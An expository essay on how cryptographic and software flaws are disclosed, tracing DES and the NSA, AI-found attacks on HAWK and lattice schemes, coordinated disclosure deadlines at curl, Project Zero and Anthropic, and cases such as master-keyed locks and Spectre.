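IBM had deliberately made the number that large. Under one of its design rules, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so the example above is exactly at the limit. Other rules made differences spread, so that an attacker would have to predict the output differences of more S-boxes. The designers aimed for an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. With a chance of one in four at best for each S-box, the attacker's chance of success would fall by a factor of about nine with every round.

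### The agreement with the NSA

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorised a withdrawal and keep resending it until the machine was empty.

The government wanted a civilian cipher at about the same time. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, would normally have designed it. According to *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000), the agency was reluctant because people who learned to crack an NSA cipher might learn how to attack its other systems. So the National Bureau of Standards asked the public for designs in May 1973, received nothing suitable, and asked again in August 1974. This time IBM submitted its cipher. The bureau, since renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published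 the design for comment in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977.

The bureau required the cipher to stay secure as long as the key was secret, even if everybody knew how it worked. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short official history, explains that all the technical specifications were to be public. IBM could meet this requirement without explaining how it had chosen the S-boxes. This was a kind of redaction in which users got the whole cipher and all its protection, but not the reasoning behind those choices.

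Coppersmith writes that the IBM team knew differential cryptanalysis well by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the reasons for its design choices secret because they would have revealed the technique. It worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened "the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography.

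The NSA stood to lose an advantage if foreign cipher designers read about differential cryptanalysis and defended against it, whereas Szilard had feared that Germany would use what it read to build a weapon. Coppersmith does not say so, but an advantage in cryptography includes being able to read other countries' messages, and the technique would have been most useful for that while nobody else knew about it. Secrecy therefore probably protected the American ability to break foreign ciphers at least as much as it protected American secrets.

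Coppersmith wrote his account twenty years later and admitted to strong opinions about DES. Readers can check the technical part because the tables have been public since the 1970s, and other researchers had worked out several of the rules from them before he published the list. His account of the motive is harder to check. He describes discussions rather than a legal order, which makes this self-censorship, but a company selling encryption in the 1970s had good reasons to do what the NSA preferred.

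It is also unclear who deserves credit for the S-boxes. In his retrospective *The Legacy of DES*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier attributes the improvement to the NSA. NIST says the NSA recommended that IBM make several changes, and reports that Walter Tuchman, the main designer, told a public workshop he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not known about. Coppersmith stresses what IBM's team knew. The NSA may have known the attack first and IBM may have found it independently, which would fit all three accounts.

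### The suspicion of a trap door

Tuchman's statement did not reassure people. An intelligence agency had asked for changes to the most important part of the cipher, and nobody would say why. Some critics suspected the NSA of weakening the S-boxes or adding a trap door, a hidden flaw that would let it read messages encrypted with DES.

They also complained that the key was too short. Schneier writes that the NSA cut it by more than half. Landau mentions persistent rumours of NSA pressure but also gives IBM's explanation that its engineers wanted to use eight of the 64 key bits to check for errors.

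Outsiders could work out how weak the short key made DES. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, calculated that a $20 million machine with a million special chips could try every key in about a day. Their early warning proved correct in 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

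The argument about the S-boxes went much worse. Critics could see that somebody had chosen the tables deliberately, but without knowing about the attack they could not tell whether the choice was meant to strengthen the cipher or weaken it. Many wrongly suspected sabotage, and IBM could not correct them without revealing the attack. Coppersmith gave this as one of his reasons for writing the 1994 paper.

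The secrecy might have caused less trouble if IBM had let a few trusted outsiders see the design rules and vouch for them. But in the mid-1970s IBM would have struggled to find anyone both qualified and independent of the NSA. Schneier writes that no one outside the agency had the expertise to analyse DES when IBM submitted it.

### The NSA asks to see papers first

By the end of the 1970s, a small academic field had grown up around DES and public-key cryptography. Its researchers had never agreed to keep anything secret, which worried the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, argued publicly that open work on codes could harm national security. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise.

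In its February 1981 report, the group recommended a trial in which authors would voluntarily send manuscripts on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold a paper, and an advisory committee could consider disputes. Authors would remain free to refuse these requests.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, dissented. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on one of his patent applications, then withdrawn it after protests. He thought the NSA had not shown that it needed the restraints, and that they would damage research the country needed to protect its own computers.

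The trial went ahead, with some authors sending in papers and others ignoring the arrangement. It never gave the NSA control over what the field published. By 1989, an NSA request not to publish could achieve little. That year the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at the company, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

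Gregory Breit's committee had much more success with fission papers in 1940, also without legal powers. But the country was close to war then, and the papers were judged by physicists whom the authors knew and respected. In 1981 the reviewer was an intelligence agency that benefited when other people knew less about cryptography. Like IBM, it might reveal an attack the author did not know about if it explained convincingly why a paper was dangerous. Authors therefore had to give up a publication on trust, and the unexplained S-boxes had already weakened that trust considerably.

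### Rediscovery

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about sixteen years, far longer than the finding that fission releases neutrons, partly because hardly anyone outside government was looking for it. By Schneier's account, no professors taught cryptography in 1974 and the field had no conferences. In 1939, by contrast, several strong laboratories were racing to do the same neutron experiment.

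The method became public in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer attacked a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, by comparing the encryptions of related messages. Biham and Shamir started work on differential cryptanalysis the same year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a version of DES shortened to eight rounds, but did not reveal the technique. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in another attack on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers.

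Within about two years, three sets of researchers had found at least part of what IBM knew. Publishing DES had helped them, because the tables IBM published prompted researchers to look for the design reasoning it had kept secret. Schneier says that the first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break the cipher, or at least to understand the NSA's change to it.

### What the silence cost, and who paid

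Banks and other users of DES benefited from a cipher that could withstand differential cryptanalysis, even though they had never heard of the attack. This is unusual among withheld results. People normally cannot use a defence they have not been told about, but IBM could build this one into the product.

The benefit to American intelligence is impossible to judge, because the NSA has not disclosed which foreign messages, if any, it read using differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s and 1980s.

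Much of the harm from the secrecy fell on other cipher designers. FEAL's designers did not know about differential cryptanalysis and built a cipher that it could break. Biham and Shamir later used the method against several other ciphers, including Khafre, one of the designs in Merkle's leaked paper. The NSA may have intended the policy to keep foreign ciphers weak, but Merkle worked for an American company. The agency also could not be sure that no other government had found the attack. A government that had found it could have used it against any Western cipher whose designers did not know about it.

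Secrecy also reduced the number of people who could look for what IBM had missed. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which uses sums of message bits and encrypted bits to reveal sums of key bits. His attack on DES needed about 2⁴³ encrypted messages, a sixteenth as many as Biham and Shamir's, and the attacker did not have to choose the messages. Landau thinks the method was probably new to the designers of DES as well.

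IBM's published rules support that view. One rule excluded tables in which a single output bit nearly always matched an XOR of some of the input bits, but it did not cover XORs of several output bits. In the fifth S-box, one input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, where an unbiased table would give 32. Matsui relied on this imbalance, which had been visible in the tables since the government published them.

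Matsui's attack came three years after the differential attack appeared in print, and the earlier work may have helped lead to it. Both attacks trace a chain of small biases through the cipher's rounds, so people who had just learned to look for one kind of bias were well placed to look for another. The timing could also be coincidence. If IBM had published the differential attack in 1975, someone might have found the linear weakness before DES was widely used. The standard could then have had better S-boxes, though foreign ciphers would have improved too.

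Neither attack did much practical damage to DES, which became obsolete because its key was too short, as the critics had predicted. But the attacks apply to block ciphers in general, so they mattered a great deal to its successors. Landau notes that the designers of the finalists for the next standard often chose their operations and number of rounds with these attacks in mind. NIST ran that competition in the open to give people little reason to suspect another trap door.

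### HAWK, 2026: telling the designers first

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a similar secret, an attack on someone else's cryptography. It told the designers within weeks and the public soon afterwards.

The target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Signatures let a computer check that a message comes from the person or website named as its sender. A large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures now in use, so NIST has been collecting replacements. HAWK, whose main attraction was efficiency, was one of nine candidates that reached the third round of a NIST competition in May 2026.

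Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher set several copies of its model Claude Mythos Preview to work on HAWK. The copies found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that HAWK relies on, and mostly helped manage the project.

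The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key length. For HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use, the estimated work to recover a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, still far too many to carry out. Anthropic carried out the full attack only on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for attacks. The attack code takes less than four hours on one server, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site.

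Anthropic shared the attack in June with HAWK's designers, who helped verify it. On 28 July it published the full method and the code, and posted the result to NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They explained on the scheme's website that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

Anthropic could not have kept the attack to itself for long. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown in an open paper that anyone who found a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve the scheme's security, and Claude found one. According to Cryptography Engineering (2026), the blog of the cryptographer Matthew Green, the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

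Other people were working on the same problem that summer. Most of the dates below come from a conference talk, *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026). The 17 July date comes from a weaker source, a security vendor's newsletter that summarises the NIST mailing list (Qtonic Quantum, 2026). The last date is when a public archive received *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026).

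| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic shares its attack with HAWK's designers |
| 25 June | Four researchers publish a different attack, which would break HAWK completely if their assumptions hold |
| 5 July | Saarinen, working with AI models, reports that one of the assumptions fails |
| 17 July | Date on the draft of a separate, weaker attack found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes |
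| 29 July | The designers withdraw HAWK |
| 30 July | Mureau and Pellet-Mary submit another attack |

Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduce the hard part of the problem to a lattice about three quarters the size the best earlier attack needed, while Anthropic's method reduces it to half that size. Their result is weaker, but two days is very little time to start and finish such a paper, so they had probably been working on it already. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, saying three or four earlier attacks had come very close. It also reports that a human reached similar results later that week.

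The failed attack of 25 June is a good example of how publication helps expose errors. The paper stated openly that its assumptions had not been tested, and someone else tested them ten days later. If the paper had gone only to a few officials, HAWK's designers might have spent the summer worrying about an attack that does not work.

Anthropic and IBM faced different circumstances, so the contrast between them is not enough to show that Anthropic behaved well and IBM badly. HAWK was a candidate that no working system depended on, and its designers could deal with the problem by withdrawing it. Disclosure was therefore much easier than it is for flaws in software people already use, where researchers have to set deadlines for a fix. The attack was also specific to HAWK, while differential cryptanalysis threatened ciphers all over the world. Anthropic, which sells AI models, also stood to gain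 from announcing that one of them had outdone the experts, whereas the NSA gained from silence.

Anthropic acknowledged that a harder case might come, in which a model found an attack with immediate effects on systems in use. It wrote that "it would be prudent to consider how researchers should react" in that case. It thought that academia, government and industry would all have to help answer the question, and it did not propose an answer.

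A finding closer to that case followed in November. Unreleased Claude models found a new quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST adopted in 2024 and that organisations are now installing. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptologists and the US government before publishing on 30 November. Anthropic had also tried and failed to turn the algorithm into a practical attack on the deployed schemes.

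Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity, had received the results two weeks before publication. The group published its assessment on the same day as the results, so users got an outside view along with the alarming news. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found no practical threat. At the key sizes people use, the new method needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves infeasible, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The method matters because it shows that enlarging the schemes in one particular way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. The group expected others to improve the attack. It advised users to continue adopting the standards and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly.

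Two weeks' notice was enough for an attack that nobody can run. If someone finds a practical attack on ML-KEM, two weeks will not be enough time to replace it everywhere, and whoever has the method will be able to read other people's messages for as long as it stays secret. The NSA was probably in that position in 1974, and it chose not to disclose what it knew.

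## How coordinated disclosure of software flaws came about and works

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software usually can't protect its users alone, because only the maker can fix the program and distribute the fix. If the finder publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before there is a fix, but if the finder keeps quiet, users stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. The usual practice today is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. Finders and software companies argued for most of the 1990s before settling on this approach.

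### From private reports to public deadlines

In November 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, or worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The center has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws ever since, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In its early years it passed reports of flaws to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and published an advisory once a fix was ready.

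This gave vendors little reason to hurry, because fixing a flaw cost money and a vendor that ignored a private report lost nothing as long as the flaw stayed private. Some finders waited months for an answer or never got one. They began posting flaws to public mailing lists instead. The best known was Bugtraq, started in 1993. Many posts included a working attack, and attackers could subscribe to the lists too. Supporters of this practice, known as "full disclosure", argued that it let administrators defend themselves and shamed vendors into acting.

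By 2001 worms such as Code Red and Nimda were causing billions of dollars of damage, and Microsoft blamed full disclosure. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the practice of publishing "explicit, step-by-step instructions" for exploiting flaws. He had good evidence that the instructions mattered. For every worm, someone had already publicly explained how to exploit the flaw it used, and some worms reused the published code and even its file names. Culp also argued that administrators didn't need the details, because they could install a fix without knowing how the attack worked.

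Culp's weakest point was about fixes. Vendors had released them before the worms struck, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them. He took this as proof that publishing attacks doesn't frighten users into protecting themselves. But it also suggests that withholding the details would have protected those users only until an attacker found the flaw independently. Culp also wanted finders to wait for a fix but proposed no limit on how long the vendor could take, and such delays had driven people to Bugtraq in the first place. The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked the essay and that nearly everyone else panned it.

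A compromise was already taking shape. In October 2000 CERT/CC had begun publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Under such a rule, the flaw stays secret for a fixed period so that the vendor can fix it, and the finder knows when it will be published. In November 2001 Microsoft proposed a common standard for reporting and handling flaws (eWeek, *Microsofts Grand Security Plan*, 2001). The compromise became known as "responsible disclosure", a phrase OpenAI borrowed in 2019 when it held back its GPT-2 language model. Many people now prefer "coordinated", because "responsible" implies that anyone who does otherwise is irresponsible.

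International standards now cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor should receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. Neither sets a common deadline. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a less formal document from CERT/CC, describes disclosure as a loop that starts when someone finds a flaw. They repeatedly consider what to do about it and who else needs to know, and stop when no further action is needed and everyone who needs to know has been told.

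### One release of curl, step by step

curl is a free program that moves data between computers, and a great many other products have it built in. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it. In October 2026 the team handled a serious flaw in much the usual way, only faster.

**The finder reports in private.** Reports to curl go through HackerOne, a website where only the finder and curl's security team can see them. This works only if the finder can identify someone able to fix the flaw, which is easy with curl, but not every project has such a person. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, have announced that they will stop work on it from April 2027. Stenberg doubts that a new team will appear by then (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*), so anyone who finds a flaw in the library after that may have nobody to report it to.

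**The vendor checks the report.** The curl team then had seven members and sent a first response within an hour on average, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Most reports did not describe a security problem. For the rest, the team and the finder worked out what an attacker could do, rated the severity and drafted a first patch. The team rated the flaw of October 2026 "high", which it had done only twice since 2021. This step works only if the vendor has enough skilled people to tell real flaws from mistaken reports.

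**A coordinator steps in if needed.** curl often doesn't need one, because people who find flaws can contact its team directly. An organisation such as CERT/CC is useful when a vendor doesn't answer, or when the same flaw affects many vendors. Vendors that share a flaw have to release their fixes at about the same time, because the first to publish reveals the flaw in the others' products. The physicists of 1939 had the same problem with Joliot, but had no coordinator whom both sides trusted.

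**The vendor prepares a fix and sets a date.** The curl team scheduled its next release for six weeks after the previous one instead of the usual eight. On 7 October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) told users that a serious flaw existed and that the fix would come on 14 October, with no details before then. The announcement alerted attackers to a flaw in code they could all read, but it left them only a week to find it before the fix came out, and it gave administrators that week to get ready. This step assumes that somebody can make a fix within weeks, which isn't true of flaws built into a computer chip.

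**The vendor publishes the fix and an advisory.** The new version came out on the promised day, and the team disclosed 24 flaws with it. For people who couldn't upgrade, Stenberg also fixed three older versions, which took 55 patches. CERT-FR, the French government's security team, passed on the advisories the same day in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026).

**Users install the fix.** This step is the slowest and the one the vendor controls least. A company that builds curl into its own product has to adopt the new version, test it and send an update to its customers. Willis (2025), writing for Google's flaw-finding team Project Zero, points out that for the end user a flaw is "only fixed when they download the update". Until then the fix can put users at greater risk, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. The step assumes that updates can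 reach users quickly, which they failed to do before the worms of 2001 spread.

### The 90-day rule

curl's maintainers wanted to publish, so nobody had to threaten them with a deadline. Other vendors have needed more pressure. Google formed Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in other companies' products as well as its own, and gave every vendor 90 days. The notice that Project Zero (2019) sends with each report explains that if no fix is out by then, the report becomes public anyway. Under a change made in 2021, if the fix arrives in time, the details stay private for another 30 days so that users can install it.

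The threat to publish works only if vendors believe it. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, despite Microsoft's objections. Windows users were probably worse off for those two days. But if a finder extends the deadline whenever a vendor says a fix is nearly ready, many more vendors will soon say the same to get extra time.

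Since July 2025, Project Zero has published an early notice about a week after reporting a flaw. The notice lists who received the report, which product the flaw affects, and when the 90 days end. One entry on its public tracker, Project Zero's *reporting transparency*, shows only that Apple received a report about "Image Frameworks" on 30 October 2026 and that the deadline falls on 28 January 2027. According to Willis, the notices were meant to help companies that build other firms' components into their own products. These companies can now ask their suppliers about a fix before the details come out.

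Announcing that a flaw exists means nobody has to infer from silence that something is hidden, but it may also show attackers where to look. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. Entries have no severity rating, so users can't tell whether to worry. Google also competes with several of the companies on the list, though it applies the rule to its own products.

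### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

The best-known study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It compares how quickly vendors released fixes for public flaws and for flaws that were still private, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq.

Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. A vendor with a 2 per cent chance of releasing one on a particular day while the flaw was secret would have an almost 5 per cent chance once it was public. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released fixes faster than companies that kept their code private. Vendors were slower when the disclosure had not come from CERT/CC, so it may matter who discloses the flaw. The results held up in a second set of data.

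This is decent evidence that publicity prompts vendors to act, though the flaws that leaked early were not a random sample and may have differed from the rest. It is not quite evidence about deadlines, because the study measures what happens after disclosure, whereas a deadline is supposed to make the vendor act beforehand. Project Zero's figures are consistent with deadlines having that effect. Vendors took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. But there was no comparison group, and vendors may have been getting faster for other reasons.

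Faster fixes don't necessarily make users safer, because disclosure also helps attackers. A deadline is worthwhile when vendors nearly always meet it, since the threat of publication prompts fixes and the finder rarely has to publish an unfixed flaw. The trade-off worsens as more vendors miss the deadline, because finders then publish more flaws that attackers can still exploit.

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

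In 2026 many vendors began to miss the disclosure deadline, because AI systems now find flaws much faster than people can repair them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, reports that researchers are using the private reporting channel on GitHub, a code-sharing site, more than ever.

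The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic, the AI company that found the attack on HAWK. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source groups use its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. The first column below comes from a message by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the second from the dashboard's November update (Anthropic, 2026).

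| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported and not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had therefore patched one flaw in sixteen by May and one in eight by November, while the number waiting tripled.

Anthropic also keeps a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry holds only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the description of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. The ledger protects the finder's claim to have been first, as Szilard's plan for dated submissions was meant to do, but reveals less.

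VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 were with maintainers and 193 were still unreported. The other 2,073 entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. The 217 include only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better measure of what maintainers have done, but it is still small compared with 5,087. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain some of its tone.

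VulnCheck also objects that the flaws hardly matter, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 it has traced to Anthropic. But Anthropic reported these flaws privately so that nobody would exploit them, and we would also expect a low number if that worked.

The complaint about wasted work is harder to answer. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws and judged 94.2 per cent of those checked to be real, but Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. It sent curl 45 reports. Of the 34 whose results VulnCheck counted, 19 did not describe a vulnerability, six were of low severity, and nine were still waiting for a decision.

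Anthropic was only one of many sources. In September 2025 curl got three or four reports a week. For part of October 2026 it got about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The team decided it could no longer handle them all in private. Since 26 October it has asked finders to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly from the start. Such flaws make up more than 90 per cent of the reports it receives.

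*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the curl project handles minor flaws in public because its team is overloaded: "We aim to not drown." An embargo takes work to run, and curl now uses one only where a leak would be really harmful. Public discussion also lets more people help check reports and repairs. Stenberg admits that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. He thinks this is acceptable for minor flaws, and for a team this overloaded it probably is.

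### Shorter deadlines

Two of the most prominent finders responded in November by giving vendors less time.

| Finder | Reports or dates covered | When details become public |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Policy of 2021 | 90 days after the report, or 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline |
| Project Zero | Policy of November 2026 | 90 days after the report, fixed or not |
| Project Zero | From February 2027 | 60 days |
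| Project Zero | From January 2028 | 30 days |
| Anthropic | Reports before 1 January 2027 | 90 days |
| Anthropic | Reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, 7 if attackers are already using the flaw |

*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) covers Project Zero's later steps, and *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (Anthropic) gives Anthropic's figures.

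Silvanovich's main argument is that AI that can find a flaw for Google can also find it for a criminal, so each week of silence now protects users less than it did. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives the same reason for Anthropic's change. The ledger offers some support, since the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to well over 1,600 between early September and early November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the same flaws during the wait. A change in bookkeeping may explain part of so sudden a jump, but even a fraction of it would be a lot of independent rediscovery.

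The two organisations disagree about what should happen after a fix. Silvanovich thinks the extra 30 days for installing it have become pointless, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and the delay gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic still generally plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich seems to be right about capable attackers when the software is open source, because anyone can read the patch. The delay may still hold back less capable attackers, like those who copied published code in 2001.

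It is more doubtful whether shorter deadlines will produce faster fixes. Arora and colleagues studied a period when vendors were often slow by choice, and publicity could change that choice. A volunteer who gets ten new reports a day can't choose to fix them all quickly. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. The company promises to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, offers 14 more days to those who are making progress, and usually accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is. If nobody replies within 15 days, it turns to an outside coordinator.

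Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national computer security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which don't automatically make them public. The requirement doesn't cover most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, because nobody is known to have exploited them.

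Pacing also has a drawback, because no deadline starts until the finder sends a report. By 2 November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Its work is therefore not leading anyone to fix those flaws, and no date is set for disclosing them.

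For flaws that Anthropic had reported by 2 November, the old 90-day limit runs out by the end of January 2027. If maintainers keep patching at their average rate since May, they will fix about 290 more by then and leave over 4,000 unfixed. Some of those will be mistaken reports or flaws too minor to repair. For the rest, Anthropic will have to choose between publishing flaws that have no fix and extending secrecy that was meant to be temporary.

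## Disclosure when no quick fix exists

A software vendor can usually write a fix and send it to users within weeks, so a 90-day deadline is at least reasonable. A download can't fix a brass lock or a processor that has already left the factory, and replacing the cryptography in a widely used system can take years. Someone who finds a flaw in any of these has to decide what to publish, knowing that many users will stay exposed for a long time.

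### Master-keyed locks

Many offices, schools and apartment buildings use master-keyed locks, where each door has its own key and one master key opens them all. *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (Blaze, 2003) showed that anyone with one ordinary key, and access to the lock it fits, could make the master key. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, had analysed the lock much as he would a cipher. The method took little skill, used cheap materials and left no evidence.

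Blaze finished the work in autumn 2002 and circulated it privately for some months in the lock trade, law enforcement and computer security. In his fact sheet, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003), he explains that he went public in January because the details seemed to be reaching criminals anyway. He had no simple remedy to offer. The safest course was to stop using master keys, and the lock designs that resisted the attack were not widely used.

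After *Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003) reported Blaze's finding in the New York Times, locksmiths sent him angry letters. Most told him both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. These complaints can be reconciled, since a trick every locksmith knows could still be news to most tenants, but Blaze dismissed them as contradictory in *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003). Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed* that the technique was more than a century old and that he and his colleagues had once used it on their hotel during a locksmiths' convention in Las Vegas.

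The locksmiths' better argument was that replacing the locks would be hugely expensive, so perhaps everyone was safer if few people knew. Sassaman (2003), in *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, reported a common view in the trade that users are poor judges of the threats they face. Cohen (2003), in a reply also titled *Keep it secret, stupid!*, asked whether Blaze had looked at what better locks cost to make, or at how burglars usually get in. Neither side had figures on break-ins, so it is hard to say how much harm the secrecy prevented or caused.

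Blaze answered that the trade had known about the flaw for over fifty years without warning its customers, who kept buying vulnerable systems while better designs failed in the market. This argument is strong for new locks but weaker for a school that already had a thousand old ones, though the school could still have divided them into smaller groups with separate master keys. Two decades later, Blaze granted that keeping quiet had "kind of worked" for about a hundred years, but he thought the internet had made it impossible and said he would do nothing differently.

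### Spectre and Meltdown

People who learned about the lock problem could at least buy a different lock, but in 2017 hardly anyone could buy a computer free of the processor flaws now called Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and run them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read data it should not be able to see, such as passwords.

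Google's Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. None of them could change the chips they had already sold. Operating systems could block Meltdown with some loss of speed, but Spectre had no complete repair, and many companies had to add partial defences to their own products. Project Zero let its usual 90-day deadline pass without publishing, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018.

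The companies could not hide the repair to Linux, because its programmers work in public. Outsiders noticed the developers rushing through a large change to how the system protects its memory. The change slowed computers down, and the stated reasons did not seem to justify the slowdown. In late December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and his explanation pointed towards the flaw. The Register reported on 2 January that Intel's processors had a serious design flaw. The companies disclosed the flaw the next day, six days earlier than planned.

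The embargo had lasted 216 days. By then Google, Microsoft and Amazon had protected much of their cloud computing, but smaller cloud companies and some operating-system projects had little or no warning. Intel had not even told the US government's computer emergency team. Two other groups had found Meltdown independently, and another had found Spectre. They also reported the flaws privately, but an intelligence agency that found them might not have reported them at all.

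### A cheaper attack on elliptic curves

In March 2026 a team led by Google announced a better attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a private key for signing messages and a public key computed from it. Ordinary computers cannot work backwards from the public key to the private one. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer do so, but no existing machine is large enough.

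Nobody has built a quantum computer that large. Institutions are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, such as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and to plan the move they need to know how big the machine would have to be. Researchers estimate this by designing a circuit, the full list of operations the computer would carry out. They then count its logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made from hundreds of physical qubits) and its Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

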